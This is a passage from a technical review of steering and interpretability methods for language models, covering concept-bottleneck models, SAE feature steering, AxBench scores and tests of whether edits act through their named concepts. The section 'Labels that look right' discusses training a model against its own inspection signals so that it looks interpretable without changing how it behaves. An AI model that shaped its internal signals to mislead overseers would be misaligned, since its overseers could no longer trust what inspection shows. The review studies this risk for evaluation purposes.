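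Koh and colleagues prevented this by training the concept scores separately and giving the second function the true labels. Steerling can't rely on that alone, because it has no labels when it generates text. Its training therefore starts by using the labelled concepts instead of the model's own predictions, then uses them only half the time in the main run and not at all by the end of mid-training. In a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues tried phasing out the labels early in the main run. The match between concepts' names and the words they made more likely stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7. Benchmark scores didn't change, so a model can evidently predict text just as well with concepts that don't fit their names.

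Guide Labs' published measures wouldn't reveal this kind of leakage. They cover whether the model detects the right topics, which words each concept makes more likely, how much the concepts contribute, and how much the named and discovered parts overlap. A direct test would take texts all labelled "tenancy law" and check whether the concept's exact strength predicts something unrelated, such as the landlord's gender.

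A second copy of a suppressed concept could also remain among the discovered ones. The independence loss, which measures this overlap, fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during mid-training but rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned model may therefore be harder to steer by suppression, even though its concepts account for a larger share of the prediction.

### Labels that look right

In *simulus shortform* on the forum LessWrong, simulus objected that training activations to match labels could make Steerling look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. simulus calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the internal signals that people use to inspect it. Such training can teach a model to produce acceptable signals without changing the underlying behaviour.

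Guide Labs' release announcement attributes over 84% of the model's prediction to named concepts and argues that editing them therefore does more than "nudging a side channel while the real work happens elsewhere". Removing the residual has only a small effect, which supports this argument, as do the steering results. The company's *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) also describes tracing a harmful output to the concepts behind it and then suppressing them.

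Editing the concepts clearly changes the text, which is good evidence against the claim that they have no effect at all. It doesn't rule out a narrower objection, that the earlier layers could determine the answer in a way no label describes, and the concept module could then assign the topics that go with that answer. The labels would be accurate, the sum would be exact and suppressing a topic would change the wording, but someone reading the concepts would still learn little about how the model reached its answer. One test would be to swap the named concepts' strengths between two texts on the same topic that call for different answers, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the answers swap too.

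Comparing the current Steerling to the forbidden technique is partly unfair. Steerling's labels describe the subject of a text, and training doesn't penalize the model for having a particular concept active, so there is little pressure to hide one. But Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to reach a decision, which would create the pressure that simulus is worried about.

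## Scoring steering and comparing the methods

The steering scores in earlier sections come from different tests, so they can't show which method works best. Tack and colleagues printed eight examples from CoCoMix. Guide Labs had a judge model rate texts from Steerling-8B and got quite different scores in two of its own tests. A fair comparison would use the same concepts and instructions for every method and score every answer the same way.

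### Three ratings for each answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, set up a test of this kind that several later papers have borrowed. It gives a model an ordinary instruction and steers the model towards some concept while it answers. A judge model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well it includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluently it reads. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

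score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Suppose, for example, that someone steers a model towards railways while it answers "How should I store tomatoes?"

| Strength | Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Good advice, no trains | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | Good advice, one remark about freight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
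| Strong | Clumsy advice for storing tomatoes in a dining car | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| Very strong | "Train" over and over | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The strongly steered answer scores higher than the moderately steered one on the concept (2 versus 1) but lower overall (1.2 versus 1.5). With an ordinary average, the strongly steered answer would also score no higher than the one without steering.

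Real answers fail in the same way. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" feature in Gemma-2-9B and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

An answer can score well with little of the concept in it, though. When asked how to say "good evening" in French with an "alcohol" feature turned up, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking, which scored 1.5. The judge can also miss the concept. When steering towards "Spain" produced code with a comment in Spanish, the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but Jørgensen and Hansen found no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

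### Why one strength is not enough

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. Stronger steering lowered the instruction rating for every method. The concept rating mostly kept rising with strength at the later layers they tested, but rose and then fell at the earlier ones.

Someone who reports only the concept rating can therefore make a method look good by increasing the steering strength. Testing a rival method at the wrong strength can just as easily make it look useless. Plotting the concept rating against the instruction rating at every strength avoids both problems, because readers can see how much of the concept each method produces for a given loss of relevance.

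Many people also want a single score, which requires choosing a steering strength. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on five instructions and scored the method on five others. Using separate instructions prevents a method from scoring higher just because its strength happened to suit the test instructions, but a choice based on five answers is noisy.

The steering strength can even affect which concept a vector promotes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, each at a different strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated task. These results show that a model needn't treat a longer vector as more of the same concept. Ordinary steering vectors may not behave this way, since Hewitt trained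 these vectors to do so. A test at one strength could miss a change of concept, and so could a test at several strengths that checks only for the intended concept.

### Prompting beats steering on AxBench

Wu and colleagues sampled AxBench's 500 concepts from a public catalogue of labels for SAE features in Google's Gemma-2 models, so each concept has an SAE feature that supposedly matches it. They tested two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

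For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The supervised methods learned from these. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The table shows average steering scores, from 0 to 2, along with how well each method detects the concept in text, measured by AUC:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
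|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the catalogue label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The figure for full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, jointly trains one direction to detect the concept and steer towards it.

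The simple baselines beat SAEs here. A difference in means, which takes little more than averaging to compute, outscored the SAE feature in about 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Both methods scored far below prompting, and the gap was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE features averaged about 0.16 on both.

The two columns also show again that a method can detect a concept well but steer with it badly. Probes are among the best detectors in the table but among the worst at steering. Choosing the SAE feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. Directions trained by gradient descent varied widely in how well they steered. ReFT-r1 was the best of the steering vectors, while a vector trained only to make the example answers more likely had the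 lowest steering score of all, 0.026.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels explain part of the SAEs' poor performance. The catalogue's labels tend to describe features in terms of particular words and miss more abstract concepts. A classifier that only counts words detected the benchmark's concepts with an AUC of 0.914, so the concepts are also largely about vocabulary. AxBench is therefore a decent test of whether a method can get a model to write about a topic, but it provides little evidence of whether the method can change how the model reasons.

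### The reply on behalf of SAEs

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines". They kept the judge's three ratings and the harmonic mean, and labelled features with the tags that people put on their Stack Exchange posts. Several other things changed too:

| | AxBench | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 catalogue labels | Up to 50 feature–tag pairs per forum |
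| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| SAE | Denser | About 10 active features per token |
| Edit | Adds the feature's direction | Clamps the feature |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores rather than tabulating them. On several forums, the average comes close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, about 0.6 on Gemma-2-9B. This is a large improvement over the 0.19 and 0.14 that SAE features scored on that model in the original benchmark, but the average is still below the score for prompting. In the abstract, they claim only near-parity with LoRA, which is more modest than the title.

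The LoRA score isn't directly comparable because nobody fine-tuned a LoRA on "baseball" or the other tags, so it comes from different and probably harder concepts. AxBench also starts with a concept and tests how well each method steers towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with the whole dictionary and keep the pairs in which a feature and a tag match best. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept can't swap it for one that has a good feature.

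Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features and that choosing a strength for each feature is fairer. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so the studies probably don't differ in this way.

They reran prompting on the same tags, which makes the comparison fairer. Steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. The features they selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their old catalogue labels, so better labels can't explain the whole improvement. Some of it comes from picking better features, as Arad and colleagues had argued.

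The method did not carry over well to Llama-3.1-8B, where Jørgensen and Hansen failed to get good steering from a public set of SAEs. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than for products. The reply gives good reason to think that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but it doesn't show that SAEs beat fine-tuning or prompting on the same task.

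### Steering with single neurons

Apart from prompting, all these methods need training or labelled examples. Steering with a model's own neurons needs neither. Each neuron in an MLP computes one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so the fixed vector can be used directly for steering. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. Many researchers had moved away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and they expected this to be less of a problem with SAE features.

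In work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that neurons look much clearer if one studies their outputs as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automated description of the text that activates this neuron doesn't mention John. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time.

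The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), tests neurons as tools for steering models and detecting harmful text. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the Jacobian lens, which links each vocabulary word to the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce it. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

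This weakens the practical case for training an SAE just for steering, since the model already contains usable directions. But if the trained methods perform about as well as the steering vectors on AxBench, neurons that match them would still be far behind prompting.

Steering neurons one at a time also shows how easy it is to find a striking example. In a run documented on the website *Neuron Persona Library*, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. With one neuron pushed up, the model replied that it was a smallpox virus. Across the whole run, it claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in about 4% of replies.

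The first push was 1.25 times as long as the model's usual activation at that layer, and the researchers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. With pushes this strong, 4% amounts to more than 34,000 odd replies. One memorable answer is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents the persona in that answer, especially since the researchers tried only one question.

### Training a model to accept descriptions

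Prompting probably does well partly because developers train models to follow instructions but don't train ordinary models to respond to an added vector. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., November 2026) describes MANCELLE-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained from the start to use a separate list of concepts as it writes.

The concepts come from an SAE on another model, Gemma-3-4B. Castillo and colleagues filtered its 65,536 features for quality and grouped similar ones, which left 844 concepts with plain-language descriptions. They cut the training text into short segments and recorded which concepts were active in each. While the new model learned to predict a segment, a separate encoder gave it a list of some concepts the segment contained and some it didn't. The main network can read this list through attention but can't change it.

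The list describes text the model hasn't seen yet, so training rewards the model for using it to get information that the words so far don't provide. Castillo and colleagues strengthened this incentive by splicing documents together, which makes it harder to predict what comes next from the earlier text. The model also learns to predict the concepts in the next segment, and it uses those predictions as its list when it writes on its own. Someone can steer the model by mixing a target list into the predicted one.

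Training therefore pushes MANCELLE much more strongly to depend on its list than it pushes CoCoMix to use its inserted vector, which only repackages information already in the activations.

The target list can be built from labelled examples or from a one-sentence description, but working from the description was hard. When the researchers picked the concepts whose descriptions were most similar to the request, the resulting list had a cosine of only 0.03 with the list built from labelled examples. A small trained correction raised this to 0.41 on new requests. A concept's description was evidently a poor guide to whether the concept would appear in the desired kind of text.

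Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 AxBench concepts, using ten instructions per concept and 12 steering strengths. They plotted the concept rating against quality, which combines relevance and fluency, at each strength. Their closest baseline was Pythia-2.8B, an older open model of similar size, which they fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. MANCELLE steered more strongly than prompting, LoRA, a probe or a difference in means did on Pythia. The difference in means came close only at strengths where text quality had collapsed.

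Another baseline steered more strongly than MANCELLE. For this baseline, the researchers also fine-tuned Pythia on their examples of steered conversations, with the concept named in the prompt. They say this comparison favours Pythia. Even so, strong steering on ordinary requests apparently doesn't need a special channel if the training includes enough examples of the task.

MANCELLE reached concept ratings similar to those from prompting two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, but its quality was lower. It was trained on less than 5% as much text as those models. It also scored slightly below the fine-tuned Pythia on general ability, with 35.0% against 38.6% on the knowledge test MMLU. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the same training data nearly ten times.

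The MANCELLE paper also compares a smaller MANCELLE, with 412 million parameters, with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data. The version with the concept channel could be steered far more strongly, or with more fluent output at similar strength. This is the best evidence that the design helps, because data and size can't explain the difference. However, the paper estimates that labelling a dataset large enough to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the training itself.

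### CoCoMix and Steerling-8B

None of these benchmarks compares CoCoMix or Steerling-8B with SAE features. AxBench and the 2026 reply don't include either model, and Castillo and colleagues don't compare MANCELLE with either.

Published scores can't fill the gap because they weren't measured the same way. Steerling's steering score after mid-training was 1.148 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.165 for SAE features on AxBench, but Guide Labs used two ratings instead of three and took its concepts from Steerling's own library. The averaging also differs, since AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, while Steerling's published figures match the harmonic mean of the average ratings. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and another gets 0 and 2. Both ratings average 1, so their harmonic mean is 1. Scoring each answer separately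 gives 0, which is more sensible because neither answer is any good.

A fair test would require training an SAE on Steerling's own activations, then steering the same model towards the same concepts with both methods at every strength. Testing CoCoMix fairly would require a version that can follow instructions, because two of AxBench's three ratings mean little for a model that can barely complete a sentence.

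### Side effects and predicting them

The instruction and fluency ratings reflect some of the damage from steering, but neither measures whether an answer is correct. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, steering inserted gold and silver medals into a calculation of a 14% tip on $47.50. The answer included the step "Divide the silver medal by 100" and never reached the correct $6.65, but the judge still gave it 1 out of 2 on the instruction rating. Measuring a loss of ability requires asking questions with known answers, both with and without steering.

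Steering can also change things that have nothing to do with the request, and people usually discover this only after trying it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap measurements could identify troublesome features in advance. The study covers 300 SAE features in each of four models. For each feature, Duan added its direction to the last token's activation at a strength of 1, in many different texts, and measured two things:

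stability = average of |cos(change in logits in one text, average change in logits)|

collateral = number of later SAE features that moved by more than 0.05 / size of the change in logits

A stability near 1 means the feature pushes the output along the same line in every text. High collateral means the feature disturbs many other features for a given effect on the output.

Duan then tried to predict both from properties of each feature that can be measured without steering. These included how closely its direction lines up with those of other features, which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the logits. For the number of later features disturbed, the rank correlation between predictions and measurements ranged from 0.38 (Gemma-2-2B) to 0.63 (Llama-3.1-8B). In all four models, these predictions were better than those based only on how often or how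 strongly a feature is active.

To see whether this helps in practice, Duan used the predictions to pick groups of 25 to 32 "clean" and "messy" features that the prediction model hadn't been trained on, then steered with them in new texts:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
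| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Clean features were significantly better on both measures in GPT-2, only on stability in Pythia, and only on collateral in Gemma and Llama, though the improvement in Gemma was tiny. The low stability in the two larger models is more worrying than the small differences between groups. Stability there was around 0.2, which means that a feature's effect on the next word differed greatly between texts, even for the features that looked cleanest. Including texts in which the feature is normally inactive may have lowered the figure.

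The strength of 1 also makes the results less informative for people who steer in practice. The Eiffel Tower demonstration used strengths of about 8 to 11 in a version of the same Llama model. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, clean features were still more stable, but their advantage on collateral faded.

The best single predictor of collateral also differed between models. In GPT-2 it was how closely neighbouring features crowd a feature's direction, and in Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits. Someone with a new model would therefore have to steer a few hundred of its features to learn what predicts collateral there, so prediction saves work only if they have many more features to choose from.

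## Checking that an intervention acts through the concept it names

A steered answer can contain the intended concept even if the edit didn't act through that concept. The edit might have made one particular word more likely, or acted on something that often accompanies the concept. A judge who reads only the finished text can't distinguish these cases, so a good steering score doesn't show that the edit worked through the concept. The easiest check needs no new data, so it makes sense to start there.

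### Random directions

Any large change to an activation affects the output, so researchers repeat the edit with many random directions that change the activation by the same amount. This shows how much of the original effect comes from the chosen direction.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) subtracted the directions of three SAE features at once in Qwen3-1.7B. The features were labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". As a control, they asked the model for a tomato soup recipe. It sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". Subtracting one of the features at the same strength left recipes intact.

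For comparison, they subtracted 50 random directions at a strength that distorted the activation about as much as subtracting the three features did. Both edits made the activation about 1.5 times as long and left it with a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the original. The placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the three features subtracted and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions subtracted. For the recipe prompt alone, the counts were 4 of 12 and 2 of 400.

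Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also checked whether subtracting any three meaningful features would have the same effect. They tried five other sets of three, matched for size, and found no placeholder codes in 360 outputs. But between 8% and 54% of these sets' outputs were degenerate by the usual measure, compared with 4% for the original set. The random directions also did some damage, cutting the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A random control is therefore most useful when researchers compare the kind of change as well as the amount.

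Passing this control shows that the direction matters. It says nothing about whether the direction's name is right.

### Tasks the model already does well

Yuan and Vlachos, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a repair that passes the random control but still fails. They tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time. It correctly judged that "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but it missed all 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice". Twelve of the 18 models identified fewer than 1% of the contradictions.

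The steering vector was the difference in means between the Llama model's successes and failures, added at layer 13 of 16. Adding it only on the types of question that involve contradictions raised accuracy on those questions from 0 to 100%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

Then they added the vector on 500 questions where the right answer was "entailment", which the model had answered with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. If the vector had improved the model's logic, it should have left these answers alone. Two further experiments suggest that it mostly pushed the model towards one label:

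- Adding a constant to the label's logit gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector, both on the original questions and on three other reasoning benchmarks. The researchers had chosen the constant to match the vector's measured effect on the logit.
- The model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Adding the vector only while it wrote the answer label repaired 100% of the failures, and adding it only during the reasoning repaired none.

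The second experiment is the more convincing one, because it directly separates the reasoning from the answer.

Some of the paper's other evidence is harder to interpret. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the other answers, but their published results show perfect accuracy on the whole dataset at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If those figures are right, a weaker intervention might distinguish the two kinds of question. A vector computed from randomly shuffled successes and failures also "repaired" every contradiction. Yuan and Vlachos explain that this vector still points along the label direction, but a truly random shuffle should put the same mix of questions in both groups and leave almost no direction between them. The diagnosis of label bias is well supported at a strength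 of 1.5 and less certain below it.

A test for side effects needs questions that the model already gets right and that offer the same possible answers as the original task. Researchers often use unrelated material such as trivia, but a push towards answering "contradiction" won't show up there because that word isn't a plausible answer to a trivia question.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

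Earlier sections gave examples of directions that detect a concept well but steer weakly. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found others that reliably detect a concept but make it less likely when added.

One study examined attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts that included refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking. For each head, the researchers computed a direction as the difference between mean activations on examples with and without the concept. They kept the heads whose directions detected the concept with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness), and steered them one at a time at more than 40 strengths on multiple-choice questions. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected three heads with a strong inverted effect and three with a strong normal one, then tested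 all 90 on new questions. One direction in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour the wealth-seeking answer less.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that whenever a text is about getting rich, eight heads together raise the logit of a wealth-seeking answer by 5, and a ninth head lowers it by 2. The net increase is 3, so the model still favours the answer. The ninth head is active in exactly these texts, so it detects the concept perfectly, but doubling its output cuts the net increase from 3 to 1. Torop and colleagues don't claim to know whether this is the real cause.

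They did find a way to predict the sign without generating any text. They run the model on a question, add the direction at one head, and measure how later heads respond. For each later head that also detects the concept:

response = average movement along the later head's concept direction / usual spread along that direction

The researchers add the direction at several strengths, compute how steeply each later head's response rises or falls with strength, and average the slopes. A negative average means that adding the direction makes the later heads respond as if the concept were absent. The sign of this average correctly classified 81% of the 90 selected heads. Accuracy may be lower for ordinary heads, since the researchers chose these 90 for their strong effects.

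The inverted heads had been undermining inference-time intervention, the method of Li, Patel and colleagues, because it pushes all the heads it selects in the same sense. Torop and colleagues flipped the heads with a negative average, which improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. All three exceptions were in Qwen. For Gemma's truthfulness, which scored 0.71 without steering, the results were:

| Goal | Original method | With flipped heads |
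|---|---|---|
| More truthful | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Less truthful | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The original method had no effect when the researchers tried to make Gemma more truthful, and it made the model slightly more truthful when they tried to make it less truthful.

Torop and colleagues searched for inverted heads, so their results show that such heads occur in many settings but not how common they are. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already reported a related problem, that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs in several datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reported that steering works better on datasets where the positive and negative activations are further apart. This separation may still predict how strongly a direction steers, but the inverted heads show that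 it doesn't reliably predict the sign. Trying both signs on new questions is a simple way to check, and counting the inputs that move each way catches failures that an average would hide.

### Other strengths

People usually check a feature's label by steering with that feature alone at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this test as one cell in a "steering grid", whose columns are different strengths and whose rows are a single feature, a group of features and random directions. Testing more cells can change what the label seems to mean.

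Qwen's "AI self-disclaimer" feature is most active on phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The researchers asked eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?", with 12 answers to each at every strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Subtracting the feature removes disclaimers, which fits its label (left half of the table), but adding it removes them too. At +500, the model began to describe itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection", so someone who amplified this feature to get more disclaimers would get fewer of them and much more philosophical text.

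A drop at high strength could just mean that the text has broken down. The usual detector, which checks for very short outputs and repeated words or characters, flagged none of the answers at +500, but their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. The answers do have a contemplative voice, but few are fluent. Only 12 of the 96 avoided repeating phrases and kept a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering.

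Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen consider a feature in Gemma-2-2B the cleaner example. Its label also mentions AI disclaimers. Subtracting it at a strength of 200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of these answers passed the stricter fluency check. The paper describes the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but by these figures most answers contained both. The label is incomplete rather than wrong, because someone who subtracted the feature to remove disclaimers would also change who seems to be speaking.

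These switches may be rare. A planned search through Qwen's 50 top-ranked features found no others, but it could easily have missed one at the strengths that changed the model's style, where the text had usually begun to break down.

### Other prompts

A steering vector that acts through a concept should keep working when someone rewords the prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test this under a restriction that resembles real use. They choose one strength for each method on separate data and then keep it fixed. Each method faces three tests, which the benchmark calls gates:

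1. On ordinary prompts, steering must make the target answers likely enough, improve on the unsteered model and have a stable effect.
2. It must not lower scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU by too much.
3. It must keep most of its effect when the prompt assigns the model a role, uses a different template, or arrives in an encoding such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

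For the third test, they divide the average probability of the target answer under stress by its value on ordinary prompts:

retention = probability under stress / probability on ordinary prompts

The models are fairly old, mostly Llama 2 and the first Gemma. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, contrastive activation addition (Panickssery and colleagues) raised the average probability of the target answer on hallucination questions from 0.59 to 0.78. A role prompt reduced it to 0.67, and Base64 reduced it to 0.49. On refusal questions, Ding and colleagues published results of all three tests for two methods on four models. Of these eight combinations of method and model, none passed the first test, four passed the second and one passed the third.

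These results are not as bad as they sound, because passing the first test requires meeting several conditions at once. For example, inference-time intervention failed the test even though it raised the probability of the target answer from 0.42 to 0.64 in Gemma-7B.

The third test has a more basic flaw: retention doesn't account for how the unsteered model performs. A vector with no effect could score close to 1 if the model itself did well on the new prompts. The one combination that passed, contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B, dropped from 0.58 to 0.48 under Base64, while guessing between two answers would give 0.5. Llama 2 may also be unable to read Base64 well enough to answer at all, in which case the test measures the model's reading ability rather than the vector's robustness. Some role prompts even raised the probability of the target answer, in one case from 0.75 to 0.86,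 but the test can't show how much of that increase came from the prompt alone. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same stressed prompts would fix these problems.

### Text built to break the label

The checks so far all start from a direction's effect on the output. We can also test directly whether its name is accurate, using text that separates the concept from the words that usually go with it. A direction named "medical emergency" should activate on "His lips are blue and he can't breathe" but not on a sentence about a museum's collection of vintage ambulances.

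Ma and colleagues did this for their SAE "reasoning" features, 100 in each setting. They inserted each feature's favourite words or short phrases into non-reasoning text in several ways, and measured the effect with Cohen's d:

d = (average activation with inserted tokens − average without) / spread of the activations

A feature counted as "token-driven" if d was at least 0.8, and as "context-dependent" if d was below 0.2 or the change wasn't statistically significant. The researchers then tested the context-dependent features on counterexamples and paraphrases written by the language model, and no feature in any setting met all of their criteria. When they steered with some of the features in a small experiment, benchmark scores barely changed.

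The insertion test is harsh because it scores each text by the feature's highest activation on any token and keeps the strongest result across all the ways of inserting words. A feature that also responds to reasoning can fail because of a single inserted "therefore". The paraphrases are stronger evidence because they keep the reasoning and remove the familiar wording.

Ma and colleagues also suggest why SAEs might capture surface cues more readily than reasoning. In their simplified model, every reasoning text contains the same cue, such as "wait", which is represented along one direction. The reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over many other directions. The SAE's penalty λ on feature strengths reduces each strength by λ/2 and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero.

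Suppose the cue has a strength of 1 and the reasoning has a strength of 0.1 along each of 100 directions. The two parts have the same total squared length, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. With a penalty of λ = 0.4, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8 and the reasoning falls to 0 along every direction. Ma and colleagues prove that, for a fixed penalty, the expected amount of reasoning that remains shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. They present this as motivation for their tests. A real SAE learns its own directions and might find one that captures a common type of reasoning.

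One way to check a steering vector is to break it into SAE features and see whether the feature for its concept is among them. Shukla tried this in *Behavior Is Not Representation* with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The concept's feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, no better than chance. This is evidence against the idea that the vectors are built from the features that share their names. But many of the concepts come from AxBench, whose SAE labels are often poor, so the mismatch may be due to the labels as much as to the vectors.

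### One direction for four tasks

Even a correct label may hold only at certain strengths or when nothing else changes. Hewitt built extreme cases of both problems. In the first, one vector steers towards four tasks, including writing with a negative tone, each at a different strength. In the second, the sum of two vectors steers towards an unrelated task. These cases are counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis's two claims, about scaling and addition.

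It isn't mysterious that a network can behave like this. Take an MLP that receives the strength x along some direction and uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

This equals 1 when x is 1, and 0 when x is 0, 2 or 3. A second copy, shifted by 2, equals 1 only at x = 3. If the first output promotes gloomy words and the second promotes French ones, a strength of 1 produces gloomy text and a strength of 3 produces French text. Hewitt's experiments show that ordinary language models also have enough of this nonlinearity for training to exploit.

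One objection is that these vectors may have little to do with the directions a model normally uses, since Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with these strange properties. Directions from averaged activations or from an SAE at least come from the model's activations on real text.

Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call those directions more natural, because an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object. He argues that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better with less loss of quality. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes his examples. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and objects mainly to relying on this without testing it.

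The reply is strongest for trained steering vectors, because training searches in the same way and could find a similar direction by accident. It is weaker for differences in means. Strange directions exist somewhere in a huge space, but Hewitt's experiments don't measure how often averaging produces one. The steering grids give a little evidence that an SAE feature's effect can change with steering strength, but the fluent examples are few and show much milder changes than a switch between unrelated tasks. Testing a few hundred ordinary vectors at many strengths, and scoring every output for all the concepts, would show how common the problem is.

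### What a steering claim should report

Yuan and Vlachos propose a checklist for reporting claims about steering, which includes the comparison with a logit bias. The other experiments suggest some additions. Someone who claims that an edit works through a named concept should report:

- how they chose the direction, layer and strength, with separate data for choosing and testing
- results for both signs and a range of strengths, including fluency and the share of inputs that moved the wrong way
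- the same results for many random directions that disturb the activation equally, and for a direct change to the target words' logits
- accuracy on related tasks that the model already did well, with the edit switched on throughout
- activations on text that has the concept without its usual words, and on text that has the words without the concept
- results on reworded prompts at a fixed strength, next to the unsteered model's results on the same prompts
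- for edits that combine several concepts, the effect of each one alone and of all of them together

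## Changing an intermediate step in the model's reasoning

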